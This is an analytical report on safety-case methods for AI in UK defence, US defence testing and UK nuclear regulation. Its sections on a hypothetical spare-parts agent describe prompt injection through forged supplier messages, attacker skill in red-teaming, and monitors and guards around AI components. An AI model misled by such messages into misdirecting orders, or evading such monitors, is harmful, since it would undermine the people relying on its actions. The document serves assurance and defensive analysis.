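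In *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. She also doubted that regulators could find enough people able to judge every kind of argument a company might make. Norway had about 100 highly trained staff for 105 offshore installations, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She expected that, with so few inspectors, safety cases would leave the US industry without adequate oversight. Inspectors who enforce detailed rules need less expertise, and civil aviation, which relies on such rules, has one of the best safety records.

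The last comparison is her weakest argument. Her paper also mentioned that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this statement bold in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore drilling would probably be more dangerous than flying however the two were regulated. In the same mailing-list discussion, Leveson herself warned against attributing differences in accident rates to how industries are regulated.

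Her slides also overstate the Nimrod inquiry's findings by claiming that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave severely criticised the regime, but he also blamed design flaws, budget cuts and careless work, and he still called safety cases "invaluable". The Nimrod safety case nevertheless closely fits her description of the bias. The people who wrote and reviewed it assumed the aircraft was safe, so the open hazards did not alarm them.

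Leveson proposes starting instead from the ways a system could become dangerous. In her method, STPA, engineers identify the limits a system must stay within and then look for anything that could make it break them. By her account, an analysis of a US missile defence system found so many ways an accidental launch could happen that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is good evidence for STPA but not against safety cases, since engineers writing a safety case could use the same analysis to decide which hazards it must address.

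### Replies to the objection

White (2014), who had written several safety cases, accepted in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, but replied that they can make only the claims their evidence supports. This reply underestimates how much freedom authors have in choosing the evidence. Hobbs (2015) went further than Leveson's critics would like, writing in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers had shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce an untainted safety case.

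Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. Reviewers can also be involved too late. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method of that name, notes that they usually take part only periodically and mostly towards the end, when changes cost more. The method therefore includes searching for defeaters and writing counter-cases, like those written against DeepMind's argument, from the beginning.

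*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds this into a procedure. The safety case's author proposes one level of the argument, then looks for challenges before adding the next. In the paper's insulin pump example, the first level has three claims, about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A challenger might produce a record of a failure that the author had called impossible, which would contradict the claim directly. Or the challenger might show that the hazard log is incomplete, which would leave the top claim unsupported without proving it false. Hawkins also keeps the argument about risk separate from arguments about staff competence or tool quality. The Nimrod documents had buried the main hazards under such material.

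The search for defeaters can suffer from the bias it is meant to correct. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process the search can become superficial and depend on who is reviewing. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, because engineers currently describe them inconsistently and others find them hard to review. However, a standard record does not give reviewers a motive to find problems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that developers will engage in motivated reasoning and recommends a dialectical method, in which they make the strongest case they can and the search for defeaters tests it. This works only if the challengers, like a good red team, have the skill and the incentive to defeat the case.

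### What the defence standard requires

Defence Standard 00-56 contains some of these remedies, including the duty to look for counter-evidence, which was neglected in the Nimrod safety case. The standard defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so somebody has to decide what is tolerable, as the project team did with H73. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, a project uses its safety case to apply for approval from the ministry's internal safety authorities, so it has to find out early which approvals it needs and what each authority will want to see.

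A companion standard, 00-055, covers software. It addresses machine learning but not other kinds of AI, so projects that use those may have to work out further requirements themselves.

### The AI policy, applied to an agent

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued version 1.1 of its AI policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The policy applies from the start of any project whose requirements lead to the use of AI. It uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for recommended practice. It covers logistics planning tools and language models used in personnel work, but not common office software where the risk is low.

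Suppose the army wants an agent, built on a commercial model, that reads messages from units and suppliers and orders spare parts. The table lists six of the policy's provisions and what the project would still have to decide under each.

| Provision | Force | Evidence the policy names | Left to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system matches the reliance placed on it | Must | None | How much confidence each level of risk requires |
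| Civilian robotic and autonomous systems get tests for military conditions | Must | Tests showing any drop in performance | How hostile the tests should be, and how large a drop is acceptable |
| The design minimises the attack surface as far as reasonably practicable | Should | None | How to measure the surface, and which attackers to assume |
| Learned behaviour meets the intent of the high-level requirements | Must | Training algorithm and data requirements | How to show that these produce the right behaviour |
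| Testing is sufficient | Should | Measures of coverage and performance | What values are good enough |
| Assurance continues after modification | Must | For updates, tests of old and new behaviour | How many tests to repeat, and with what attacker |

#### Confidence

The policy deliberately has no scale of dependability. Risk owners, the officials who answer for a system's risks, judge whether the evidence is adequate. A railway engineer can look up the failure rate for SIL 3, but the spare-parts team would have to choose its own target and defend it. One risk owner might accept 300 test orders without an error and another demand 3,000, and both could say they had complied.

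Where AI replaces people or older software, the project may be able to argue that the new system is at least as good. If clerks misdirect one order in 1,000, the rule of three suggests that about 3,000 representative orders without an error would support that claim for routine work. The argument is weaker against an enemy, because someone who finds a message that fools the agent could use it on every depot at once, but would have to fool each clerk separately.

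#### The military delta

The ministry uses "military delta" for the difference between the conditions a civilian product was designed for and those of military use. The policy mentions the greater likelihood of malicious action by an adversary in particular. The effect can be large even if the agent itself stays the same. Let f be its failure rate on ordinary messages, g its failure rate on hostile ones and h the share of messages that are hostile. Then

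overall failure rate = (1 − h) × f + h × g

If f is 0.1% and g is 10% (both invented values), the overall rate is 0.3% when 2% of messages are hostile and 2.1% when 20% are. The enemy decides how many hostile messages to send and can work to increase g, so a rate measured in civilian use is little help in estimating either the number of hostile messages or g.

The duty to identify and test the military delta appears in the part of the policy on robotic and autonomous systems, a term the ministry uses for physical platforms such as vehicles. The spare-parts agent is a "digital system", and the part on digital systems says only that staff should identify the system's operating limits. Other provisions fill much of the gap by requiring staff to define the operating context, test up to and including its boundaries, and demonstrate safe behaviour beyond them. But these tests were designed for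 unusual inputs, and a prompt injection could arrive in an ordinary message from a real supplier about a spare part the army needs.

#### Attack surface

Reducing the agent's attack surface would mean letting fewer people put text in front of it and giving it fewer tools. The project could remove its access to the open web and let it order only from approved suppliers. Reducing the attack surface is only a "should", but analysing reasonable security threats and putting guards in place are compulsory, and staff must report all remaining known vulnerabilities to the risk owner.

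Such a report can list only vulnerabilities that someone has found. The policy does not specify how skilled the testers must be or how long they must try, so a weak red team would produce a short list and make the system look safer. Google DeepMind's experiments with agent swarms showed that a model can resist every attack from one tester and fail a third of the time against a better one. This gap in the policy matters more in defence than in most industries because a foreign intelligence service can probably afford attackers as skilled as the better tester.

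#### Lost traceability and sufficient testing

Like the railway standard, the Ministry of Defence's policy acknowledges that machine learning often breaks the link between requirements and software at the point where engineers would normally divide a high-level requirement, such as "order the correct part", into low-level ones. The project must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

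A team that trains its own image classifier has the material to attempt this, but a team that buys access to a commercial language model usually does not, because the developer keeps the training data and methods private. The policy also requires staff to assure and document the provenance of all training data, which a customer of such a developer could hardly do. Suppliers that build on third-party software must make a compelling argument that it has not undermined confidence in the result, but the policy gives no example of such an argument.

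The policy suggests showing that testing was sufficient by measuring how much of the operating limits, the requirements and the model's internal structure the tests covered. Coverage of the internal structure means little for a neural network, as CENELEC found. Coverage of the operating limits is more useful, but nobody can list every message that a supplier might send. The project could test every known type of message, and its coverage figure would still not account for an attacker who invents a new one.

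#### Changes

When staff update an AI system with new training data, they must test both its old and its new behaviour, to catch cases in which the model can no longer do something it used to do correctly. They must also show that performance is still satisfactory after substantive changes to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new processor or operating system, and must monitor performance in use. A new version of the commercial model would clearly call for revalidation, but a stronger attacking model might not. The policy requires staff to monitor the operating environment, but the project would have to decide whether a stronger attacking model counts as a change in it.

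#### Reasons for leaving so much open

The Ministry of Defence argues that AI techniques and uses vary too much for it to prescribe how to resolve every difference from conventional software. Its cover note describes the policy as "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools are still in development. Staff who cannot comply with a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the extra risk. But the ministry must not adopt AI for a use if the uncertainty in the assurance is too great.

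This lets a project adopt better tests without waiting for the policy to be revised. A policy that fixed the number of attacks in 2024 would already be out of date. But it also creates the difficulty that Leveson described, because every risk owner has to judge a different argument. With no agreed standard of evidence, a project team under pressure can persuade itself that it has enough.

### Templates for autonomous systems

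The ministry had already paid for more detailed help. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote five safety-case templates for its research laboratory, Dstl. The templates are for autonomous systems that contain machine learning, and they cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor based on machine learning, and changes to the system over time. They use CAE and include generic defeaters for each subject, which the team discussed at two workshops with people from the ministry and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

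Bloomfield and colleagues describe the templates as scaffolding to help engineers work out and explain their own argument, not as forms to fill in. In one pattern, the author replaces the claim that a component has some property, such as reliability, with a claim that it meets a set of requirements. The side-claim is that the requirements capture the property, so they must be well defined, complete and valid. For the spare-parts agent, "the agent orders safely" might become "the agent never orders from an unapproved supplier and never exceeds its budget". An attacker who made the agent order the wrong part from an approved supplier, within budget, would show that the requirements were incomplete.

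The sensor template draws on evidence from real and simulated trials and from the development process, including whether the training data were adequate. The monitor template adds guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, so that it does not rely on the machine learning component alone. It also includes recovery actions if something goes wrong, and the author must justify that the guards are sufficient in combination. The template for change covers whether the owner has agreed the right changes, has implemented and deployed them correctly, and has adequate infrastructure for making them.

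Defeaters can also reduce the stated confidence in a claim. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a sensor is reliable enough if the trials were realistic, and 90% confident that they were. The assessor can then be only about 86% confident in the sensor (0.95 × 0.90), unless there is some reason to trust it even if the trials were unrealistic. Bloomfield and colleagues call such calculations very much a research topic. They expect assessors in many cases to address the doubts until they judge them insignificant, and to describe the remaining confidence as "adequate" instead of calculating it.

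No template is dedicated to attacks. The structure can include them as defeaters, but the author of a safety case has to think of them and add them in several places: the trials may have included no hostile inputs, one input may fool both the sensor and its monitor, and someone may tamper with an update. The templates also suit a vehicle with a camera, the kind of system used as their example, better than an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and makes purchases.

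### The first year of the policy

Each part of the ministry has had to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who provides an annual statement on whether that part is following the policy, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first set of statements, from organisations including the armed services, the nuclear weapons establishment and the ministry's police force. It describes the work as being at a "formative stage", with some organisations not yet using AI.

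These officers make sure that somebody else has the right process for testing and certifying systems, but do not test or certify systems themselves. This is useful, but their statements cannot replace a safety case for a particular agent. After Nimrod, the obvious danger is that an annual statement will confirm that the process exists without anyone checking the substance. The requirement for auditable evidence helps only if auditors examine the evidence closely.

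The most significant problem in all the statements was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but turning the general policy into guidance for specific uses was still "an ongoing task". The shortage directly affects the provisions in the table, because they rely on local experts to decide what evidence is enough.

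For industry, the ministry suggests supplier questionnaires and model cards, short documents describing a model's purpose and limits. The organisations also asked for more consistent contract terms. These could give the spare-parts project things that JSP 936 alone cannot, such as notice before the supplier replaces the model, the supplier's adversarial test results, and access for the army's own red team.

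The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that some of its organisations lack the maturity to act as "intelligent customers", meaning buyers who understand a product well enough to challenge its supplier. In 2009, Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project team for failing to be an "intelligent customer" at any stage. The ministry has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, with the first review due by November 2026.

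## US defence: waived requirements and a smaller test office

British risk owners decide for themselves how much evidence about an AI system is enough. The United States has an independent office that oversees military testing and reports to Congress, so a project team there should find it harder to approve its own weak evidence. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. In January 2026 his department, which by then called itself the Department of War, set a target to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release.

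### How the department accepts a system

One of the two kinds of approval that matter most for an AI agent follows operational testing, in which military users try a system under realistic conditions. The services have their own test organisations, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees their work. DOT&E judges whether the tests were adequate and whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat. US law requires operational testing for major weapon programmes.

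The other approval is an authorisation to operate (ATO), in which a senior official formally accepts the security risk of running software on the department's networks. The official relies on a security assessment and a list of known weaknesses.

Neither approval requires a safety case. A test report records how the system performed, and an ATO records that someone accepted the security risk. Under a separate system safety standard, engineers log hazards and officials accept the risks that remain. But nobody has to combine all this evidence into one written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

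When someone drops a test, a reviewer reading a safety case can see which claim now lacks support. An American approval may look the same with or without the test, unless someone records what the test would have shown.

An ATO also might not cover all the harm an agent can do. If the US Army adopted the spare-parts agent from the British example, the ATO would mainly deal with protecting data and networks. If a forged message led the agent to order the wrong parts, the agent would still be using access that the official had approved.

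### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) on 9 January. It directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers so that the latest models are in use within 30 days of public release. The strategy also makes meeting this deadline "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

The memorandum lists ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. It cannot waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons, but a commercial model added to an existing planning tool is probably not a major weapon programme. Most of the rules for testing such a model would be department policy, which the board can waive.

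Hegseth also wants rapid ATO reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts an authorisation granted by another. In a safety case, this would be a substitution step, with the side-claim that the system has the same tools, permissions and inputs in both places. That is often false for an agent, though plausible for a word processor.

Two of the strategy's seven priority projects concern agents. Agent Network covers battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce a playbook for quickly and securely developing and deploying agents in administrative work. The strategy requires metrics for speed of deployment, usage and mission impact, but none specifically for failures or successful attacks.

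### The case for speed

The memorandum's central judgement is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech that month, quoted by Air University, Hegseth said the department now treats testing, ATOs and other barriers as operational risks.

A good argument for this is that soldiers who wait for a better tool go without its protection, and test reports don't include the resulting losses. The older model may also be less secure. In Google DeepMind's agent-swarm tests, for example, Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more attacks than the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a long review of Argon would have left its users with the more vulnerable model.

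The trade-off can be written down. Let d be the harm done by each month of delay and T the length of the review in months. Let q be the chance that the new model has a serious flaw, e the chance that the review finds it, and D the harm the flaw would otherwise do. The review reduces expected harm only if

q × e × D > d × T

As an invented example, suppose q is 10%, e is 50% and D is 200 units of harm, so the review prevents 10 units on average. If each month of delay causes 5 units of harm, the review justifies a delay of up to two months. If a war raises the harm from delay to 20 units a month, the review justifies a delay of only up to two weeks.

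So a department at war could reasonably accept less testing than a railway. But this argument depends on estimates of q and D, which few people other than independent testers can supply. D could be very large if many units use the same model. In November 2025 Hegseth said he meant to increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk, but a flaw that nobody finds during acquisition becomes an operational risk when the system enters service.

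### The cuts to the test office

The order to shrink DOT&E came seven months before the AI strategy. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gave the office a week to send redundancy notices to civilians outside the 30 remaining posts and immediately put its senior executives on leave. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which also reports that 106 of the 126 posts had been filled.

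The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. The table shows the authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
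| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The areas add up to only 89 posts in May 2025 because the list omits units that the reorganisation abolished. One of these handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times (2026). The cyber programme, whose skills are probably closest to those needed to attack an agent, has recovered almost completely.

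The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. However, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from 2.1 to 3.8, based on the January 2026 staffing level. The ratio is crude because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff, but employees also told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some outside their expertise. They mentioned a particular gap in electronic warfare. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

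The department's fastest purchases get the least oversight. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual acquisition steps. Staff feared that the services could use this pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The cuts may not explain the low figure, because the pathway lies outside the office's formal mandate. But Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight, and the cuts left far fewer people to do that work.

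GAO concluded that the reductions limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, but it also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Much of its evidence about the risk came from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden defect, but this is not very reassuring, because an office with fewer testers would be expected to find fewer defects even if just as many existed.

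### What 30 days allows

A new model needs to be revalidated, and the 30-day target limits the time for this. Published reviews of AI developers' arguments give a rough idea of how much work it could take. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took roughly four person-months, so doing as much work in 30 days would take about four people working full-time. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk rating came out at least seven weeks after the rating.

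The comparison is loose because neither group had to approve a military system. DeepMind's reviewers worked part-time and were partly trying out a method. METR was assessing a developer's claims about catastrophic risk, and its schedule left time for Anthropic's comments. A dedicated team could work much faster, but revalidation would require new tests, and both groups worked from documents without running any.

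Some of that testing would fit easily into 30 days. A team could complete 3,000 representative trials by running 100 a day, and software can run them if it can also judge the results. Adversarial testing takes more people. The attacks on Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch took thousands of hours, and even 2,000 hours would occupy 12 full-time testers for the month.

A department with three million personnel can afford teams of this size for one model, but it uses many. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that in May it increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Suppose that each supplier releases three models a year, that each model runs in 20 systems with different tools and permissions, and that revalidating one system takes one person-month. The total is

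8 × 3 × 20 = 480 person-months a year

or 40 full-time reviewers, almost as many people as DOT&E has civilian posts.

If the department doesn't have those reviewers, it can still meet the target and preserve most of the evidence. Testers could start before the public release if suppliers gave them early access. The department could also deploy a new model within 30 days with restricted permissions, as RobotCorp would after a model change. For example, a planning agent might draft orders for two weeks before it was allowed to send any. The memorandum allows both approaches but doesn't require them.

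Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. Kane and Chaudhry also acknowledge that fluent recommendations with exact coordinates may lead operators to trust a model too much.

### The dispute over waivers

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 article for government contract lawyers, objects that the strategy turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". Treating testing as a blocker means that the people who want a test have to justify the delay, instead of the project having to justify skipping it. The article also argues that the "any lawful use" wording required in AI contracts shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government.

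The department can reply that the board has no power over statutory requirements, and that rules written for slower technology need exceptions. Kane and Chaudhry, who are otherwise critical, agree that removing many non-statutory barriers was long overdue.

The British AI policy also allows exceptions, but only if staff assess and manage the extra risk. The American memorandum sets no such condition for the board. It also doesn't require the board to record which claim a waived test would have supported, who accepts the resulting doubt, or when the waiver expires, so the next official to rely on the system may not know that the evidence is missing. A waiver that recorded these three things would be close to a residual doubt in a safety case.

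In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expects the board to shorten the time for testing and authorisation. It also expects the department to keep demanding strict cybersecurity, so a waiver may leave suppliers with much of the work.

### Changes later in 2026

In June the President put more emphasis on testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes "assurance" one of four pillars of AI policy and requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gives defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard test methods for review, and calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Arms Control Association interprets the June directives as adding restraints to the push for adoption.

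Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 requires new models to be in use within a month and names no office responsible for assurance. The first objection is mistaken. NSPM-11 calls for models "without delay", but the 30-day limit comes from the January strategy. The second is partly right, because NSPM-11 names the officials who must write the test methods but no office to check each system against them.

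One provision requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can withdraw or materially modify an AI system that its forces depend on without official knowledge and approval. This would solve a problem that RobotCorp could not. An army with such a contract could keep the tested version in service until it had revalidated the next one, but it would have to resist pressure from its own department to update.

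By February 2026, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had still filled only three of its ten posts, according to GAO findings described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Automation may help with part of the work. The Army launched Project Gatekeeper in October to speed up software accreditation, and *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that frontier models will soon assist with its security tests. These models could run far more attacks in 30 days than people can.

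Congress has pushed back, mostly through funding and reporting requirements. ArcaMax reported that negotiators for the 2026 budget expressed concern about the cuts and provided $336 million for test activities, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. They also asked DOT&E to report within 60 days on the effects of the reorganisation, but it had not done so by May.

The defence bill for 2027 could go further. The House version, listed on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, whose senior rank the reorganisation abolished. The Senate version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section on an alternative test pathway for certain programmes. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, and in September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026).

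Guidance on testing agents is harder to find. NSPM-11 does not mention agents separately, and the January strategy offers only the promised playbook for administrative agents. In September the department introduced procedures for how staff build software with AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). An agent in service also needs tests of how it uses its tools when someone tries to mislead it, which these procedures do not cover.

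## UK nuclear regulation: a trial safety case for AI

Britain's nuclear regulators, like the US defence department, want industry to adopt AI sooner. From September 2025 to March 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency ran a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies examine a proposed technology together before anyone applies to use it. The regulators worked with companies that might use AI to determine what a safety case would have to contain. ONR brought in more than 20 people from ten organisations.

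ONR published the results in April in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). The companies involved were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services, and the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station. Britain's workplace safety regulator, its defence nuclear regulator, the University of York, and the testing company TÜV SÜD also took part.

### Three jobs for image recognition

The companies proposed using AI to inspect welds and to handle radioactive waste.

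| Job | What the AI would do | Performance | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Sort X-ray films into "cleared" and "with defects", then pick out the defects that need action | Target: find 90% of defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with such defects and a sample of the rest |
| Waste sludge | Judge how runny the sludge is from video of falling drops | Target: at least two drops right in every three | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the storage skip |
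| Waste sorting | Recognise particular items by sight | About 80% detection so far | A gamma detector checks the items the AI identifies |

Each AI would learn one task from labelled examples and would not change after that. This makes it much easier to assess than a language model, because a person can look at the same film and check its answer.

The weld target is fairly easy to demonstrate. If the AI found only 90% of defects, it would have about a 5% chance of finding 29 in a row (0.9²⁹), so 29 independent test defects without a miss would be enough. But an AI that only just meets the target misses one serious defect in ten, and rechecking a sample of the films it clears will catch few of them. Suppose 10,000 films include 100 with serious defects, and the AI wrongly clears 10 of those. A radiographer who rechecks 5% of the cleared films has only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the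 10.

ONR describes the 90% target as the current industry standard, so the AI might be no worse than present practice. However, one model may miss the same kind of defect on every weld, whereas different radiographers probably overlook different things. Most welds are sound, but the developers had trained and tested their models without any images of normal welds, so the tests cannot show how often the AI would reject a sound weld.

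Manual waste sorting currently puts no items in the wrong category, and the company wants to keep it that way. An AI that detects 80% of items cannot achieve this alone. As ONR describes it, the gamma detector checks the items that the AI has identified. It would catch an item the AI picked out by mistake, but it could catch an overlooked item only if it also measured everything else.

### The mock case and its gaps

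The participants organised their discussion around part of a mock safety case. Its structure came from an earlier sandbox in 2023, for which the safety consultancy Adelard had drawn up the "mock safety, security and environment case". ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes that sandbox, which covered AI for monitoring the condition of plant structures and for controlling a robot in a sealed glovebox.

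The top claim in the 2023 version is that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. A substitution step replaces this with the claim that the system meets its requirements. The side-claim is that a system that meets them is acceptable, so the requirements must cover safety, security and environmental impact. The 2023 version then splits the main claim by time. The 2026 participants therefore worked with three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. They found gaps in the evidence for all three.

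The first claim is difficult because nobody can fully specify an AI's behaviour in advance. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), one of two reports that ONR commissioned, explains that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they would probably write a conventional program instead. ONR adds that when requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear reference point for what counts as a failure.

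The second claim mainly lacks supporting data. Nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds, so developers may have to train on artificial images of defects or images from other industries. The sludge project did not yet have a training set. Its developers expected to make one by dropping materials of known runniness in a test rig, but they would then have to show that real sludge behaves the same way. Companies that buy an AI may also find that the supplier treats the necessary evidence as a trade secret.

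The third claim needs a rule for deciding which changes require revalidation. ONR thinks that not every change should require repeating all the work, and wants operators to define a proportionate way to assess the effect of each one. But Adelard expects any change to the training process to require complete revalidation, because even reordering the training data can significantly alter the resulting model.

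### Why a goal-setting regime can accept AI

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. The participants had also looked at more ambitious uses than the companies first suggested, and when ONR announced the results, it took this as proof that existing regulation leaves room for companies to use AI safely in more ways. The report itself makes a more cautious claim, that whether each system can meet safety requirements will depend on its detailed design and how the company uses it.

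British nuclear law mostly sets goals. An operator must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, but the law does not prescribe how. The operator can therefore make a case for the AI and its surrounding system together, arguing that a missed weld defect is tolerable because other barriers would also have to fail before anyone was harmed. This argument is harder to make under a standard that lists techniques. The rail software standard, for example, rated machine learning "not recommended" at every SIL, regardless of where engineers would use it or what else would protect the train.

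The same openness makes ONR's finding weak evidence about AI, though by Good's measure it is much stronger evidence about the law. A regime that bans hardly any technique in advance is likely to be compatible with a new one, so the participants would probably have reached this conclusion whether or not the three systems could be made safe.

British nuclear practice is also less open in its details. Operators normally justify safety software in two parts: "production excellence", which means showing that the developers followed good practice at every stage, and "independent confidence-building measures", which are separate checks on the finished product. Adelard doubts that either works well for AI, because good practice is still unsettled and independent checkers can do little except test the model from outside. A rail assessor faces much the same obstacles.

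A nuclear operator, by contrast, can propose another kind of argument. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) recommends that ONR consider replacing the two parts with more detailed use of claims, arguments and evidence. Inspectors would then have to judge more for themselves, which was one of Leveson's objections to safety cases. ONR acknowledges that both regulators and companies need people who understand AI as well as the plant.

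### How Adelard grades AI uses

Adelard grades a use partly by how much the AI can do without a person. It rates the relative risk as low at the first two levels, where the AI either only supplies information or recommends an action that an operator must accept. It rates limited control, where the AI takes simple actions within set bounds, such as adjusting one valve, as medium risk. Full autonomy, where the AI plans sequences of actions across several systems, is rated high. Adelard warns that even an advisory system could be dangerous if it misled staff about a critical operation.

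A second grading combines the effect of a failure with the chance of noticing it.

| Would monitors or staff notice the failure? | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Low | Medium |
| No | Low | Medium | High |

The table omits frequency because Adelard considers it too hard to estimate for AI. For example, a model may fail on inputs unlike its training data, and nobody knows how often such inputs will occur. The operator cannot get the frequency from the model either. Some models attach a confidence score to each answer, but Adelard advises against treating the score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

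Adelard concludes that it is not currently feasible to make an AI component as reliable as conventional software. An operator can still justify using one by arguing that the plant tolerates its failures, that something else prevents those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds.

The last argument may not need a very low failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sorting waste by hand gives a worker a radiation dose of 1 unit per shift, and that rescuing a broken-down sorting robot gives the rescuers a total dose of 20. The robot reduces the total dose if it breaks down less than once in 20 shifts. By the rule of three, about 60 shifts without a breakdown would support that claim. The operator would still need a separate argument that the robot does not put waste in the wrong category.

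### Conventional protection around the AI

Most of the safety argument therefore depends on the equipment and people around the AI. Adelard describes much the same monitors as the British defence templates, covering the AI's inputs, internal state and outputs, and is most confident in simple limits on outputs. For example, a mechanical stop prevents a valve from opening too far, whatever the AI does.

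Such limits don't justify using the AI, however. As Adelard points out, a random number generator with the same stop would be equally safe. The operator also has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller, and tighter limits make this harder.

Monitoring inputs is less dependable. A program can check that a temperature reading is within range, but checking whether a photograph resembles the training images usually takes another learned model, with many of the same weaknesses. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors for now. The usual alternative is a human supervisor, but that person has to notice the problem and take over in time.

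ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as operators learn how often the AI is wrong. This is a sensible way to gather evidence that does not exist before deployment. It works best for errors that another check reveals. If the gamma detector never measures the items that the AI overlooks, operators will not learn how many it overlooks, even after months of operation.

### Generative AI, agents and attackers

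Adelard lists chat assistants for operators and designers among the possible first uses, provided they have little or no direct effect on safety functions. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. Developers cannot generally eliminate these, so the surrounding system has to catch them. False statements are more dangerous if engineers use a model's output in a design or a safety case without checking it.

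Adelard puts agents at the highest level of autonomy. It thinks nobody is likely to be able to list everything an agent might do, let alone decide which sequences of actions are safe. A monitor could then react only after the plant had entered an unsafe state. Adelard expects that, unless methods improve greatly, full autonomy will be limited to work with no safety significance, or to settings where physical barriers contain the consequences, as with a robot in an enclosed space. It wants regulators to develop methods for lower levels of autonomy first.

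Those methods may be some way off. Adelard first drew up its route map in 2021, and in the 2026 update it judges that the industry is still early in the first phase, which should take one to two years. General-purpose AI tools become justifiable only in the third phase, on a timescale of three to ten years.

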